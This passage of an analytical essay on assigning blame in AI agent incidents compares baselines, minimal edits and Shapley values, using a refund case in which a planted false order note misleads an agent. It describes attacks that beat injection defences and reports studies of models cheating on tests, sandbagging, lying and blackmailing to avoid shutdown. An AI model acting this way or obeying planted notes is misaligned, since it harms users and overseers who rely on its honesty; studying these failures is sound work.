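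The results also depend on the model. With Llama 3.3 70B, Zhu and colleagues found that MELON cut average attack success from 29% to 1%, but He and colleagues, using a partly different set of attacks, measured a fall from 15% to only 10%. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, an agent using the same model completed roughly 20% fewer ordinary tasks with AttriGuard than without it. Each extra call is another chance for the repeated decision to differ for harmless reasons.

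He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, with feedback from the defence. With Gemini 2.5, the attacker beat MELON in 50 cases and AttriGuard (at level 3) in 4. Every success against AttriGuard involved an action that could pass for a reasonable step in the user's own task.

The refund case has this feature as well. The customer did ask for money, so the message has far more influence than the order note, and CausalArmor would raise no alarm. MELON's masked copy would have no request to act on and would probably refund nothing, so its tool calls wouldn't match those of the original run. AttriGuard's rewriting preserves statements of fact, and the false line about pre-approval is worded as one, so the refund could easily survive the rewriting. These defences detect actions that the user's task doesn't explain, and here the task explains the refund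 even though the note is false.

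## The typical baseline: putting an ordinary input in its place

Deleting the customer's message in the refund case mostly confirms that the customer asked for a refund. An investigator can learn more by replacing the message with an ordinary refund request from another customer. If the agent then pays the wrong refund almost as often, the original customer's wording made little difference.

To do this for every input, the investigator first chooses a reference class, which is the set of cases that supply the ordinary inputs. It might be all the order notes attached to refund requests at this shop in the past three months. The investigator draws inputs from the class, puts each one in the actual input's place, re-runs the agent and averages the results. If H(x) is the harm rate when the agent reads x and the rest of the context stays the same, then

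effect of x = H(x) − average of H(b) over inputs b drawn from the reference class

Replacing each input with an ordinary one from the shop's own refund conversations gives the effects calculated earlier: 0.05 for the message, 0.55 for the note and 0.00 for the system prompt. The message has little effect because the agent still reads the false line about pre-approval when it handles another customer's request, so it issues the wrong refund nearly as often.

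An ordinary note also leaves no gap in the context, so the agent reads the kind of text it usually reads. This avoids one of the main concerns about deletion.

### One ordinary input or many

Comparing the actual input with a single ordinary one is quick, but the result depends on which one the investigator picks. Suppose the reference class contains 20 order notes. The harm rate is 0.02 with each of 19 plain notes, and 0.62 with the last one, which mentions that the shop has refunded this customer before. The average is (19 × 0.02 + 0.62)/20 = 0.05, as in the refund case. The false note has an effect of 0.58 compared with any of the plain notes, but −0.02 compared with the last one. An investigator who wanted to clear the false note of blame could choose the last one and present the comparison as a fair test.

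The averaged effect, 0.55, is the mean of the 20 separate effects. A similar result holds for SHAP, a popular method of scoring how much each input contributed to a model's output. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) proves that scoring against many baselines at once gives the average of the scores against each baseline alone.

An average can hide large differences between messages, though. Suppose half of the ordinary customer messages have a harm rate of 0.85 and the other half 0.25. Wording then matters a great deal, but the average is still 0.55, and the effect of the actual message is still only 0.05 because its harm rate happens to fall near the middle. The investigator should therefore report the spread as well as the average. Thirty different messages, run once each, are enough for a rough average, but measuring the spread requires running individual messages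 several times.

### Norm theory

Psychologists have studied how people make this kind of comparison when they have no data. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, argue that people often work out what was normal only after an event has happened. The event brings to mind similar past cases and imagined alternatives, and it seems abnormal if people can easily think of different outcomes.

One experiment they discuss concerns a Mr. Jones, who died when a truck ran a red light and hit his car. In one version of the story he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early. Participants then wrote down how his family might complete the thought "if only". Of the answers that mentioned the route or the time, over 80% changed the unusual one back to normal. (Later experiments with 684 people, in *The impact of past behaviour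 normality on regret* (2018), replicated a related finding, that people associate more regret with bad outcomes of unusual behaviour.)

Kahneman and Miller conclude that a cause must be something that could easily have been otherwise, so people can't offer a default value as a cause. A value can be common without being the default. Young, elderly and female drivers are common, yet Kahneman and Miller observe that people often explain odd driving by saying that the driver is one of these, and rarely by saying that the driver is a middle-aged man.

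This supports the typical baseline as a description of how people explain events, but it also shows that the comparison can go wrong, because the cases that come to mind after an incident are not a random sample. Kahneman and Miller describe how readily people build a norm from one example, as when someone who sees a single, enormous insect of an unfamiliar species expects the next one to be just as big. An investigator who remembers one vivid conversation with the agent could make the same mistake. Drawing cases at random from the shop's logs avoids it.

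People keep some features of an event fixed when they imagine alternatives, and an investigator has to do the same deliberately. If the conversation is about an order for a $900 laptop, the replacement should be an ordinary note that fits that order. A note about a $30 kettle would contradict the rest of the conversation, and the agent may react to the contradiction.

### Ranking alternatives by normality

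The Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause accepts any alternative that would have prevented the outcome, which is why all three inputs count as causes of the refund. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, narrow the choice. They start from the 2005 version of the definition and add a ranking of worlds, where a world gives a value to every variable in the causal model. They write s ⪰ s′ when world s is at least as normal as world s′. An alternative now counts only if

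s(alternative) ⪰ s(actual)

The ranking may leave two worlds incomparable, usually because each is more normal than the other in some respect. When that happens, the alternative world doesn't count.

In their example of a match and oxygen, M is 1 if the match is lit, O is 1 if there is oxygen, and F is 1 if there is a fire. The equation is F = min(M, O), so a fire needs both.

| World | M | O | F | Compared with what happened |
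|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| No lit match | 0 | 1 | 0 | At least as normal |
| No oxygen | 1 | 0 | 0 | Less normal |

Either change would have prevented the fire, so the original definition counts both the match and the oxygen as causes. With the ranking, only the match is a cause, because air without oxygen is far less normal than what happened. If the fire instead breaks out in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the equation is the same but the ranking changes. A world without oxygen is then normal enough to count, so the oxygen becomes a cause too.

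We can apply the same steps to the refund, again treating a harm rate below 0.10 as "no refund":

- An ordinary order note brings the harm rate down to 0.05 and makes the conversation more normal, so the note is a cause.
- Deleting the customer's message prevents the refund, but a conversation in which the customer writes nothing is less normal than what happened. Ordinary messages are normal enough, but in the example above none of them brings the harm rate below 0.25. The message is not a cause.
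- Changing one word of the system prompt prevents the refund, but no conversation at this shop has used that wording. The prompt is not a cause.

When an outcome has several causes, Halpern and Hitchcock grade each one by the most normal world in which changing it prevents the outcome. They use this grading to explain why people who know of many causes usually mention only one.

Their test can count more inputs as causes than the averaged effect does, because it requires only one sufficiently normal alternative that prevents the harm. If one ordinary message in a hundred would have led to no refund, the customer's message could count as a cause even though its averaged effect was close to zero.

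The ranking also corrects the odd result that the antidote was a cause of the man's survival although nobody had poisoned him. The antidote matters only if we imagine a world with poison and no antidote. If poison and antidotes are both unusual, that world is less normal than the actual one because it contains poison, but more normal because it lacks the antidote. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, and the antidote is not a cause. By the same reasoning, a filter is not a cause of safety if nobody attempted an attack.

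Some philosophers will object that this makes causation depend on opinions about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations remain objective and that the ranking never changes which counterfactuals are true. In their view, judgements of actual causation are partly judgements about responsibility, so we shouldn't expect them to be as objective. They add that people can defend and criticise a ranking on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to in court. In the refund case, the harm rates correspond to the equations and the reference class to the ranking.

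### Change analysis

Accident investigators use a similar method called change analysis. *Change Analysis*, a textbook chapter, associates it with the management oversight and risk tree (MORT), an approach to system safety from the U.S. Department of Energy, and recommends it for preventing accidents as well as investigating them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024) sets out the steps:

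1. Describe the operation that went wrong.
2. Describe a comparable operation that went well.
3. Compare the two and list the differences.
4. Work out which differences contributed to the accident.
5. Combine the results with those of other methods.

In the Department's example, a worker with a jackhammer struck a 13,200-volt cable. An environmental group that normally only supported such projects had taken charge of this one. Nobody had carried out the usual design and safety reviews, the drawings didn't show recent changes to the electrical system, and the design placed a sump directly above the cable. The worksheet lists each of these beside what should have happened or had happened before, then records its likely effect.

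At the fourth step, investigators of an AI agent can copy each difference into the saved context and re-run the agent, whereas the accident investigators had to judge the effect of a missing review from the evidence. Software can also list every difference between two contexts, which helps because, as the Department acknowledges, analysts may overlook subtle changes. But no two conversations are alike, so the list will be long and mostly irrelevant.

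Finding the comparable operation takes more care. It has to be a different conversation that ended well, because a re-run from the same context has the same inputs, which leaves no differences to list.

Change analysis also works best when something did change. The Department explains its purpose with the example of a system that worked 99 times and failed on the 100th. An agent that does harm in 1% of ordinary runs has a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of completing 99 runs without harm. If it then fails on the 100th, there may be no change to find, and an investigator who insists on finding one will blame a difference that did not cause the harm.

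### Ordinary for whom?

The choice of reference class can determine which input gets the blame. Suppose this customer normally writes short, polite messages, and someone has added the false line to most of the notes on the customer's earlier orders. Suppose also that most other shops using the same agent have system prompts without the word "quickly" and order notes that mention refunds more often. Each cell below gives the average harm rate with ordinary inputs, followed by the effect of the actual input.

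| Reference class | Customer's message | Order note | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| This customer's earlier conversations | 0.25; effect 0.35 | 0.50; effect 0.10 | 0.60; effect 0.00 |
| This shop's refund conversations | 0.55; effect 0.05 | 0.05; effect 0.55 | 0.60; effect 0.00 |
| All shops using the agent | 0.50; effect 0.10 | 0.20; effect 0.40 | 0.08; effect 0.52 |

The message has the largest effect in the first row, the note in the second and the system prompt in the third.

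Even within one shop, the result depends on which messages the class includes. The average harm rate of 0.55 for ordinary messages comes from refund requests. If the class included every message to the shop, and only one in 20 asked for a refund, that average would fall to about 0.03. The effect of the customer's message would then rise to 0.57, slightly above the note's.

Herren and colleagues show the same problem with a simple formula, f = −2X₁ + 1.5X₂ + 0.5X₃. They use Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, to score each input when all three equal 1.

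| Ordinary values of the inputs | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, independent of one another | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Centred on 0, tending to rise and fall together | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Centred on the actual values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, knowing the value of one input changes which values are ordinary for the others, so the credit for each input shifts. In the third, the inputs get no credit because they are compared with values scattered evenly around their own. Herren and colleagues consider all of these choices plausible in some circumstances but "far from interchangeable".

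Another of Hart and Honoré's examples, discussed by Kahneman and Miller, helps with the choice. A man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife compares today with other days and blames the parsnips, while his doctor compares him with other patients and blames the ulcer. Similarly, the first row of the refund table helps explain why this customer got a wrong refund today but not on earlier occasions. The third row helps explain why this shop's agent pays wrong refunds that other shops' agents would not.

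The question doesn't always determine which class to use. If the ranking of the inputs changes between two reasonable classes, the investigator should report both results. A class may also be impractical to use. A customer may have only two earlier conversations, too few for a reliable average. Other shops may refuse to share their prompts, and a borrowed prompt may mention tools that this agent doesn't have.

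### Hazards that are always there

The system prompt has an effect of zero in the first two rows of the refund table, although changing one word of it would have prevented the refund. Every run at this shop has the same flaw in its system prompt, so an investigator who compares the shop's runs only with each other can't detect it. A standing hazard is a hazard like this one, which is present in ordinary runs as well as harmful ones.

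Halpern and Hitchcock report the same worry from a referee, who feared that their account would never count a typical event as a cause if its absence would be atypical. They also discuss a puzzle raised by the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. A homeowner asks a neighbour who is known to be unreliable to water some flowers, the neighbour doesn't, and the flowers die. If such a failure is typical of this neighbour, people may be less inclined to call it a cause, and a reputation for negligence would then look like a defence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing such a person, but would find the neighbour no less morally culpable.

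Kahneman and Miller found a similar difference between what people regret and what they criticise. In their example, two drivers each pick up a hitch-hiker who robs them. One almost never picks up hitch-hikers and the other often does. Of 138 people, 88% expected the first driver to feel more regret, but 77% expected others to criticise the second more severely. So an operator can't avoid criticism merely by showing that it usually used the dangerous prompt.

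Organisations can also come to see a hazard as ordinary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage that the design did not allow for in the rubber seals of the booster rockets' joints. Those flights had returned safely, and the engineers and their managers gradually came to accept the damage as a tolerable risk. Challenger then launched on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed, and seven astronauts died. Comparing that launch with earlier ones identifies the cold as a difference, but it can miss the faulty joint design, which all the flights shared.

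Norm theory suggests one way this can happen. According to Kahneman and Miller, each time people observe a behaviour, it seems more normal when it happens again, even if they discounted the first occasion.

An agent's system prompt can drift in the same way. Suppose the shop had edited its prompt three times, and the edits had raised the harm rate in the refund case from 0.05 to 0.20, then to 0.40, and finally to 0.60. The final prompt has an effect of 0.20 compared with the version just before it, but 0.55 compared with the original.

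Repetition can also hide a planted input. Suppose a share q of the shop's order notes contains the false line and the rest are harmless. An ordinary note then has an average harm rate of 0.60q + 0.05(1 − q), so the effect of the false note is

0.60 − [0.60q + 0.05(1 − q)] = 0.55(1 − q)

The effect falls to 0.275 if the false line is in half the notes, and to zero if it is in all of them. An attacker who corrupts the whole database would do far more damage than one who alters a single note, yet under the typical baseline, the false line would get no blame.

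One repair is to draw the ordinary inputs from an earlier period, before the drift or the attack began. The Department of Energy allows investigators to compare an accident with the previous shift, week or month, or with the operation as its designers intended. These can give very different answers. If the environmental group in the cable accident had been skipping safety reviews for a year, a comparison with last month would show no change, while a comparison with the design would show it at once. (The second is closer to the required baseline, because it uses what ought to have happened.)

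Investigators can also combine change analysis with barrier analysis, which doesn't depend on finding a change. In barrier analysis, as the Department describes it, investigators list the protections that could have stopped an accident and assess how each one performed. The Department's barrier analysis of the cable accident found that the worker had no protection against electric shock, because nobody required any for jackhammering. The change analysis worksheet doesn't mention this, presumably because working without such protection was normal. For the refund, investigators would ask which checks could have stopped the false note from leading to the payment.

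The harm rate in ordinary runs also matters, because the effect does not include it. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a month and 5% end in a wrong refund even when every input is ordinary. Searching for unusual inputs would explain none of those 50 wrong refunds.

Finally, the investigator can widen the reference class to include other shops, which raises the effect of the system prompt from zero to 0.52. The most direct way is to put other shops' prompts into the saved context and re-run the agent. Comparing the shops' overall rates of wrong refunds is easier, but less reliable, because the shops may also differ in their customers, products and refund policies.

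A wider class helps only if someone in it uses a different input. If every shop bought the same prompt from one supplier, the effect would be zero again. The investigator would then have to test a prompt that nobody uses, such as the same one without the word "quickly".

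## The minimal-edit baseline: changing as little as possible

The minimal-edit baseline is the smallest edit that prevents the harm. The edited prompt can be a useful comparison even if no shop uses it, as long as it is almost identical to the real one. This baseline requires no reference class, so it can expose a hazard that every ordinary run shares, such as the word "quickly" in the system prompt of the refund case.

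### From closest worlds to smallest edits

In Lewis's theory, we start from a changed condition, such as the agent never having read an email, and ask what happens in the possible worlds most like ours. An investigator looking for a minimal edit instead starts from the preferred outcome and looks for the world most like ours that contains it.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such searches to explain automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of an income of £30,000, and that it would have lent to someone earning £45,000. The applicant learns what would have to change without having to understand the bank's model. To find the explanation for an input x and a model f, they look for an alternative input x′ that solves

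arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the original input and the alternative, x′. The first term, weighted by λ, penalises an alternative whose output is far from y′, and the second penalises one that is far from the original. In practice, one solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

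An agent that acts by chance has no single output to aim for, so the target becomes a harm rate:

minimise d(C, C′) subject to H(C′) < t

C is the actual context, C′ is the edited context, H is the harm rate, and t is the threshold, which is 0.10 in the refund case. The investigator solves the problem separately for each input.

Standard optimisation software can adjust the numbers in a loan application gradually, but text changes a whole word at a time, so the investigator must propose edits and test them. Deleting each word of a 400-word system prompt in turn, with 30 re-runs each, would take 12,000 runs before any replacement words were tested. Investigators therefore usually report the smallest edit they tried, which may not be the smallest possible.

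### Smallest by which measure?

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the closest counterfactual depends on the distance measure. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With distances in raw units, the closest alternative had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they scaled each measurement by how much it varied among students, the closest alternative had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. The first result suggests that the student's prediction depended on grades, and the second suggests that it depended on the exam.

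For another student, the raw measure produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. Wachter and colleagues conclude that finding a *possible* world matters at least as much as finding a close one. They compare this to image recognition, where barely visible changes can make a model give a picture a completely different label. A meaningless string of characters that happened to stop an agent from paying would explain the payment similarly poorly.

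Measures of how much a text has changed also disagree. Bonagiri and colleagues repair failed runs by correcting one step, and they choose the correction that leaves the most words in their original positions. Adding one word at the start of a sentence moves every later word, so the sentence is scored as almost entirely rewritten. They compared this measure with one based on meaning, using steps for which at least two corrections worked. The same correction ranked first on both measures for 90% of steps in arithmetic problems but only 52% in medical web searches.

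In the refund case, any of the three inputs can be blamed, depending on the choice of measure. Each edit below brings the harm rate under 0.10. The edit to the message restates the customer's request in stiff legal language, which makes the agent cautious. The edit to the order note deletes the false line, and the edit to the system prompt replaces "quickly" with "carefully".

| Input | Words changed | Change in meaning (0 to 1) | Would the new text be ordinary at this shop? | Work for the shop |
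|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | 25 | 0.04 | No | Impossible |
| Order note | 9 | 0.31 | Yes | 10 minutes |
| System prompt | 1 | 0.12 | No | 2 days of testing |

Counting the words changed favours blaming the prompt, comparing meanings favours blaming the message, and judging edits by plausibility or ease of repair favours blaming the note. The note is easier to repair because correcting one record is quick, whereas a new prompt affects every conversation and needs testing.

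Which edit counts as minimal also depends on the threshold for the harm rate. The rate is 0.08 with "carefully" in the prompt and 0.02 with the false line deleted from the note. If the investigator had required a rate below 0.05, the one-word edit would have failed, and the smallest edit that met the threshold might have been one to the note.

Two edits can tie for smallest even when the measure and threshold are fixed. In the version of the invoice case where the agent needs both approvals to pay, changing "approved" to "rejected" in either document prevents the payment. The two edits are equally small, but each would place the blame on a different document. If either approval is enough, editing one document doesn't prevent the payment, but a search across the whole context can find the pair of edits that does. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* describes the general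 problem.

This 2026 paper divides counterfactual explanations into necessary reasons, which may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be many. A minimal edit is enough to prevent the harm, but other edits might also have prevented it. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several different explanations, not just the closest one.

### Objections from credit scoring

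Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that these explanations are more subjective than they look. A year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income on a scale based on one lender's data, and to $10,000 on a scale based on another's. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different explanations, and neither scale reflects how hard the applicant would find each change.

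They also point out that a person may not be able to change one item in the data without changing others. An applicant who needs a higher income may take a better-paid job, lose credit for length of employment and be refused again. An edit to an agent's prompt can have side effects too. Replacing "quickly" might prevent the wrong refund but also make the agent slow to pay customers who are owed money, and re-running only the case with the wrong refund would not reveal this.

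They also object that lenders retrain their models, so advice that was correct in January may be wrong by June. A model might also score applicants with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target ends up worse off. Similarly, an operator can't assume that a one-word fix will still work after the agent's model is updated, or that a more forceful instruction will work better than "carefully".

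For questions of blame, the most serious objection from Barocas and colleagues is that an explanation naming the easiest thing to change can leave out what mattered most. A lender might tell an applicant to reduce a debt when the decision depended largely on race. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In the refund case, a report that named only the word "quickly" would leave out the false order note, which raises the harm rate by 0.55 compared with an ordinary note.

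Choosing the explanation gives power to whoever makes the choice. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that explains how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate most profitable for the lender. The company that supplies an agent could likewise choose a measure of edit size that puts the blame on the operator's prompt, while the operator chooses one that puts it on the note.

US credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, and official guidance suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for other applicants. This method is close to a typical baseline, and it can identify a serious weakness that the applicant can't easily fix. A search for the smallest change would tend to miss such a weakness.

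### When an edit changes more than intended

The one-word edit in the refund case has a puzzling feature. Deleting the entire system prompt lowers the harm rate only to 0.45, yet changing one word of it lowers the rate to 0.08. Testing other edits to the same word explains why:

| What replaces "quickly" | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.60 |
| "promptly" | 0.59 |
| "politely" | 0.44 |
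| The word is deleted | 0.43 |
| "thoroughly" | 0.09 |
| "carefully" | 0.08 |

The edit lowers the harm rate by 0.52, but removing the demand for speed accounts for only about 0.17 of that. The rest comes from the instruction to take care, which the edit added, so the full effect greatly overstates the contribution of "quickly".

Aditya and Gerson found the same kind of problem in real models. In one environment, a model often cheated on a number-guessing task by searching the file system for the answer. To find out whether the pressure of a test mattered, they presented the task as a casual game, and cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's written reasoning showed that the casual version encouraged it to look for a hidden trick, which gave it a new reason to cheat. The fall may therefore understate the effect of the test.

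An edit can also change too little. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading that a score above 50% would lead to its "unlearning". Aditya and Gerson suspected that it thought the user wanted a low score, so they added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure its maximum ability. It still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs, or 35%. In many of them, it noted the new sentence but found reasons to disregard it. More thorough edits reduced the rate to 6.3%. If they had stopped at the first edit, they would have underestimated how much of the behaviour came from confusion.

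One way investigators can guard against these errors is by paraphrasing, which tests whether the meaning of a phrase matters or only its exact wording. In the table, "promptly" preserves the harm and "thoroughly" prevents it almost as well as "carefully", so the agent is responding to meaning. Aditya and Gerson similarly clarified the user's intention to DeepSeek R1 in two quite different ways, and both largely stopped the underperformance.

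Random edits of equal size test whether the agent is simply unstable. The investigator might change ten other randomly chosen words in the prompt, one at a time. If the harm rate stays near 0.60 each time, the position of the original edit matters. If four of the ten changes also bring the rate below 0.10, the investigator has little reason to single out "quickly".

Reading the agent's reasoning after an edit can show whether the edit had its intended effect. In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 found a note admitting that someone had tampered with a test, and was later asked whether it had seen anything suspicious. It lied in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4% when it came from an employee. Aditya and Gerson checked the model's reasoning to see whether it trusted its own notes more, and found that it doubted the note at similar rates in both cases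 (12.2% and 16.6%). They tentatively concluded that it was trying to be consistent with its earlier self. This check can miss an edit's effect, because a model can respond to an edit without mentioning it.

The investigator should retest the selected edit with fresh runs. An edit with a true harm rate of 0.20 has about a 4% chance of producing harm in at most 2 of 30 runs, which would put it below the threshold. If the investigator tests 20 such edits, the chance that at least one passes by luck is nearly 60%.

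### Testing edits on a large scale

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates this kind of investigation. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new responses for each. A separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs, using the same yes-or-no question for every response. The edits are targeted and many are very small, but they are not strictly minimal.

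In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short program. In 26 of 30 responses, it described the function call randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. When the investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. In another case, Gemma had to look up the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and it requested those of a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared only as a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped the behaviour.

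To check whether their edits were sound, Karvonen and colleagues also described each one by its purpose, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and had another agent redo it. Of 1,637 claims about how edits affected Gemma, 204 failed this check. Another 139 involved edits that changed more than one thing. So about a fifth of the claims had one of these faults, even after an earlier filter for clear explanations.

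Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, could predict the results without running the edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. They scored the predictions from 0.5, no better than guessing, to 1, meaning every edit that worked got a higher probability than every edit that didn't. Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three activation-reading tools.

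The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Of the 479 cases where the feature caused the behaviour, one tool's output stated this explicitly in only 3. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive evidence only. An investigator who can re-run the agent should therefore test the edit directly.

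CHIVE's results may not carry over to rare incidents. It studies only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses, and it tested the tools with edits that changed the rate by either at least 50 percentage points or at most 15. Investigating an agent that does harm once in 200 runs would take far more re-runs, and the harmful behaviour may have no single clear cause.

### Do more proposals produce more culprits?

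Bonagiri and colleagues blame a step if any one of K proposed corrections works, so adding proposals can increase the number of blamed steps but never reduce it. If each proposal independently has a 10% chance of working, a step has a 27% chance of being blamed with three proposals and a 65% chance with ten. In a run of eight such steps, the expected number blamed rises from about two to about five.

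They don't report the number of culprits for different values of K, but their other results suggest that it rises with K. They say that with three proposals, most repaired runs had only one or two steps to blame. In a later test with five proposals per step, 615 steps in arithmetic problems had at least two corrections that worked. These steps came from at most 96 repaired runs, an average of more than six culprits per run. The samples were different, so the extra proposals may not explain the whole increase.

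Repairs may also have been too easy because the model that proposed corrections could see the correct answer, although its instructions said not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer, the success rate of proposals fell from 63% to 41% on difficult web questions but barely changed on arithmetic. A correction that supplies the answer can make a run succeed when applied at almost any step, including one that contained no error.

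Investigators can reduce the problem by testing the same number of proposed corrections at every step and reporting the share that work. A step where 4 of 5 corrections work is a stronger suspect than one where only 1 of 50 does.

### Asking the model for its own minimal edit

An agent that could name the smallest change that would have altered its decision would save a great deal of work. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models could do this for simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. They had each model judge every possible combination of these attributes, so they knew which changes would reverse its answer.

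When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models suggested changes that worked 97% of the time on the income data but were usually much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked how a house would have to differ to be worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its answers proposed the largest house, with the most rooms and floors, that the data allowed. When asked for the smallest change instead, the models succeeded only 36% of the time on the income data, because they changed too little. Across all three datasets, they found the exact smallest change only 14.9% of the time.

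Training can improve such predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of CHIVE's experiments, and both then predicted how new edits would change their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. But the improvement doesn't seem to come from special self-knowledge. When two small models trained on the same data about one of them, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. An agent's account of what would have changed its behaviour is therefore a suggestion to test, much like one from any other model that has read the transcript.

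### A cause, or a cheap place to intervene?

Small edits can have large effects on serious behaviour. In the experiment by Hopman and colleagues, removing one instruction cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. If the instruction never prevented blackmail, it was necessary for the blackmail in about 79% of the runs where it occurred (0.68/0.86). But the 18% rate is still above the 0.10 threshold from the refund case, so an investigator using that threshold would have to keep looking.

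The result also complicates the usual description of such experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall their 2025 finding that, in simulated scenarios, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. That description points to the threat of shutdown, but Hopman and colleagues' edit points to an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's goals. Both may have mattered. Aditya and Gerson distinguish factors that give a model a reason to act from factors that lead it to act on a reason it already has. The threat could be the first kind of factor and the instruction the second.

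Separating the effects of the threat and the instruction requires testing all four combinations of their presence and absence. The 86% and 18% figures cover only the two conditions with the threat. If the instruction produces no blackmail without a threat, it is a poor candidate for sole blame, no matter how much removing it helps.

The way researchers find harmful scenarios can also make small edits look more important than they are. Lynch and colleagues warn that their scenarios often include details tailored to the models they were testing. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves, they may stop at a point where undoing the last adjustment is enough to prevent the harm. That adjustment is then the minimal edit, even if the rest of the scenario did most of the work. (Lynch and colleagues add that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original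 blackmail tests.)

Showing that a phrase caused a harm does little to show that whoever wrote it was at fault. Some philosophers would call a phrase a cause if changing it prevents the harm, whatever its size. The Halpern-Pearl definition supports them, since it requires only some alternative that would have prevented the outcome. In this sense, the programmer who named the parameters "max" and "min" caused Gemma's mistake, even though the names were ordinary and the mistake was Gemma's.

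In the refund case, the evidence favours treating "quickly" mainly as an easy place to intervene. Neutral replacements leave the harm rate above 0.40, and the agent rarely makes a wrong payment when the order note is ordinary, even with "quickly" in the prompt. The evidence for blaming "quickly" would have been much stronger if "politely" had worked as well as "carefully".

The operator may still be right to change the word, since a safeguard that takes little effort is worth having no matter who was to blame. But a safeguard that works against one false note may fail against another, so the operator should test the new prompt with many differently worded false notes before relying on it. Someone also still has to correct the shop's records.

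## Dividing blame among inputs, and between inputs and model

The false order note and the word "quickly" both contributed to the wrong refund, so the shop may want to know how to divide the blame between them. Their separate effects are 0.55 (the false note compared with an ordinary one) and 0.52 ("quickly" compared with "carefully"). These can't serve as shares because they add up to 1.07, which exceeds the harm rate of 0.60. The sum counts some refunds twice, because changing either the note or the word prevents a refund that needed both.

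### The Shapley value

Game theorists use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, to divide a joint result among its contributors. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, each employee's share is the amount by which profit rises when they arrive, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

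For an agent, inputs take the place of employees, and an input "arrives" when the actual text replaces its baseline. With n inputs, the share of input i is

share of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the harm rate when the inputs in S are the actual ones and the rest are at their baselines. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

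Suppose a coding agent wipes a customer's database whenever its context contains both a password that someone left in a file and an instruction to proceed without asking. If either is missing, it never does. With both absent in the baseline, the credit is as follows:

| Order of arrival | Credit to the password | Credit to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Password, then instruction | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction, then password | 1 | 0 |
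| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose the password has been in that file for years, and the investigator uses an ordinary day's file as the baseline, so the baseline already includes the password. The harm rate then rises from 0 to 1 when the instruction is added, whatever the order, so the instruction gets all the blame and the exposed password gets none. If the instruction has also been there for years, the baseline harm rate is already 1, and there is no increase to divide between them.

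This follows from a general property of the Shapley value:

sum of the shares = actual harm rate − baseline harm rate

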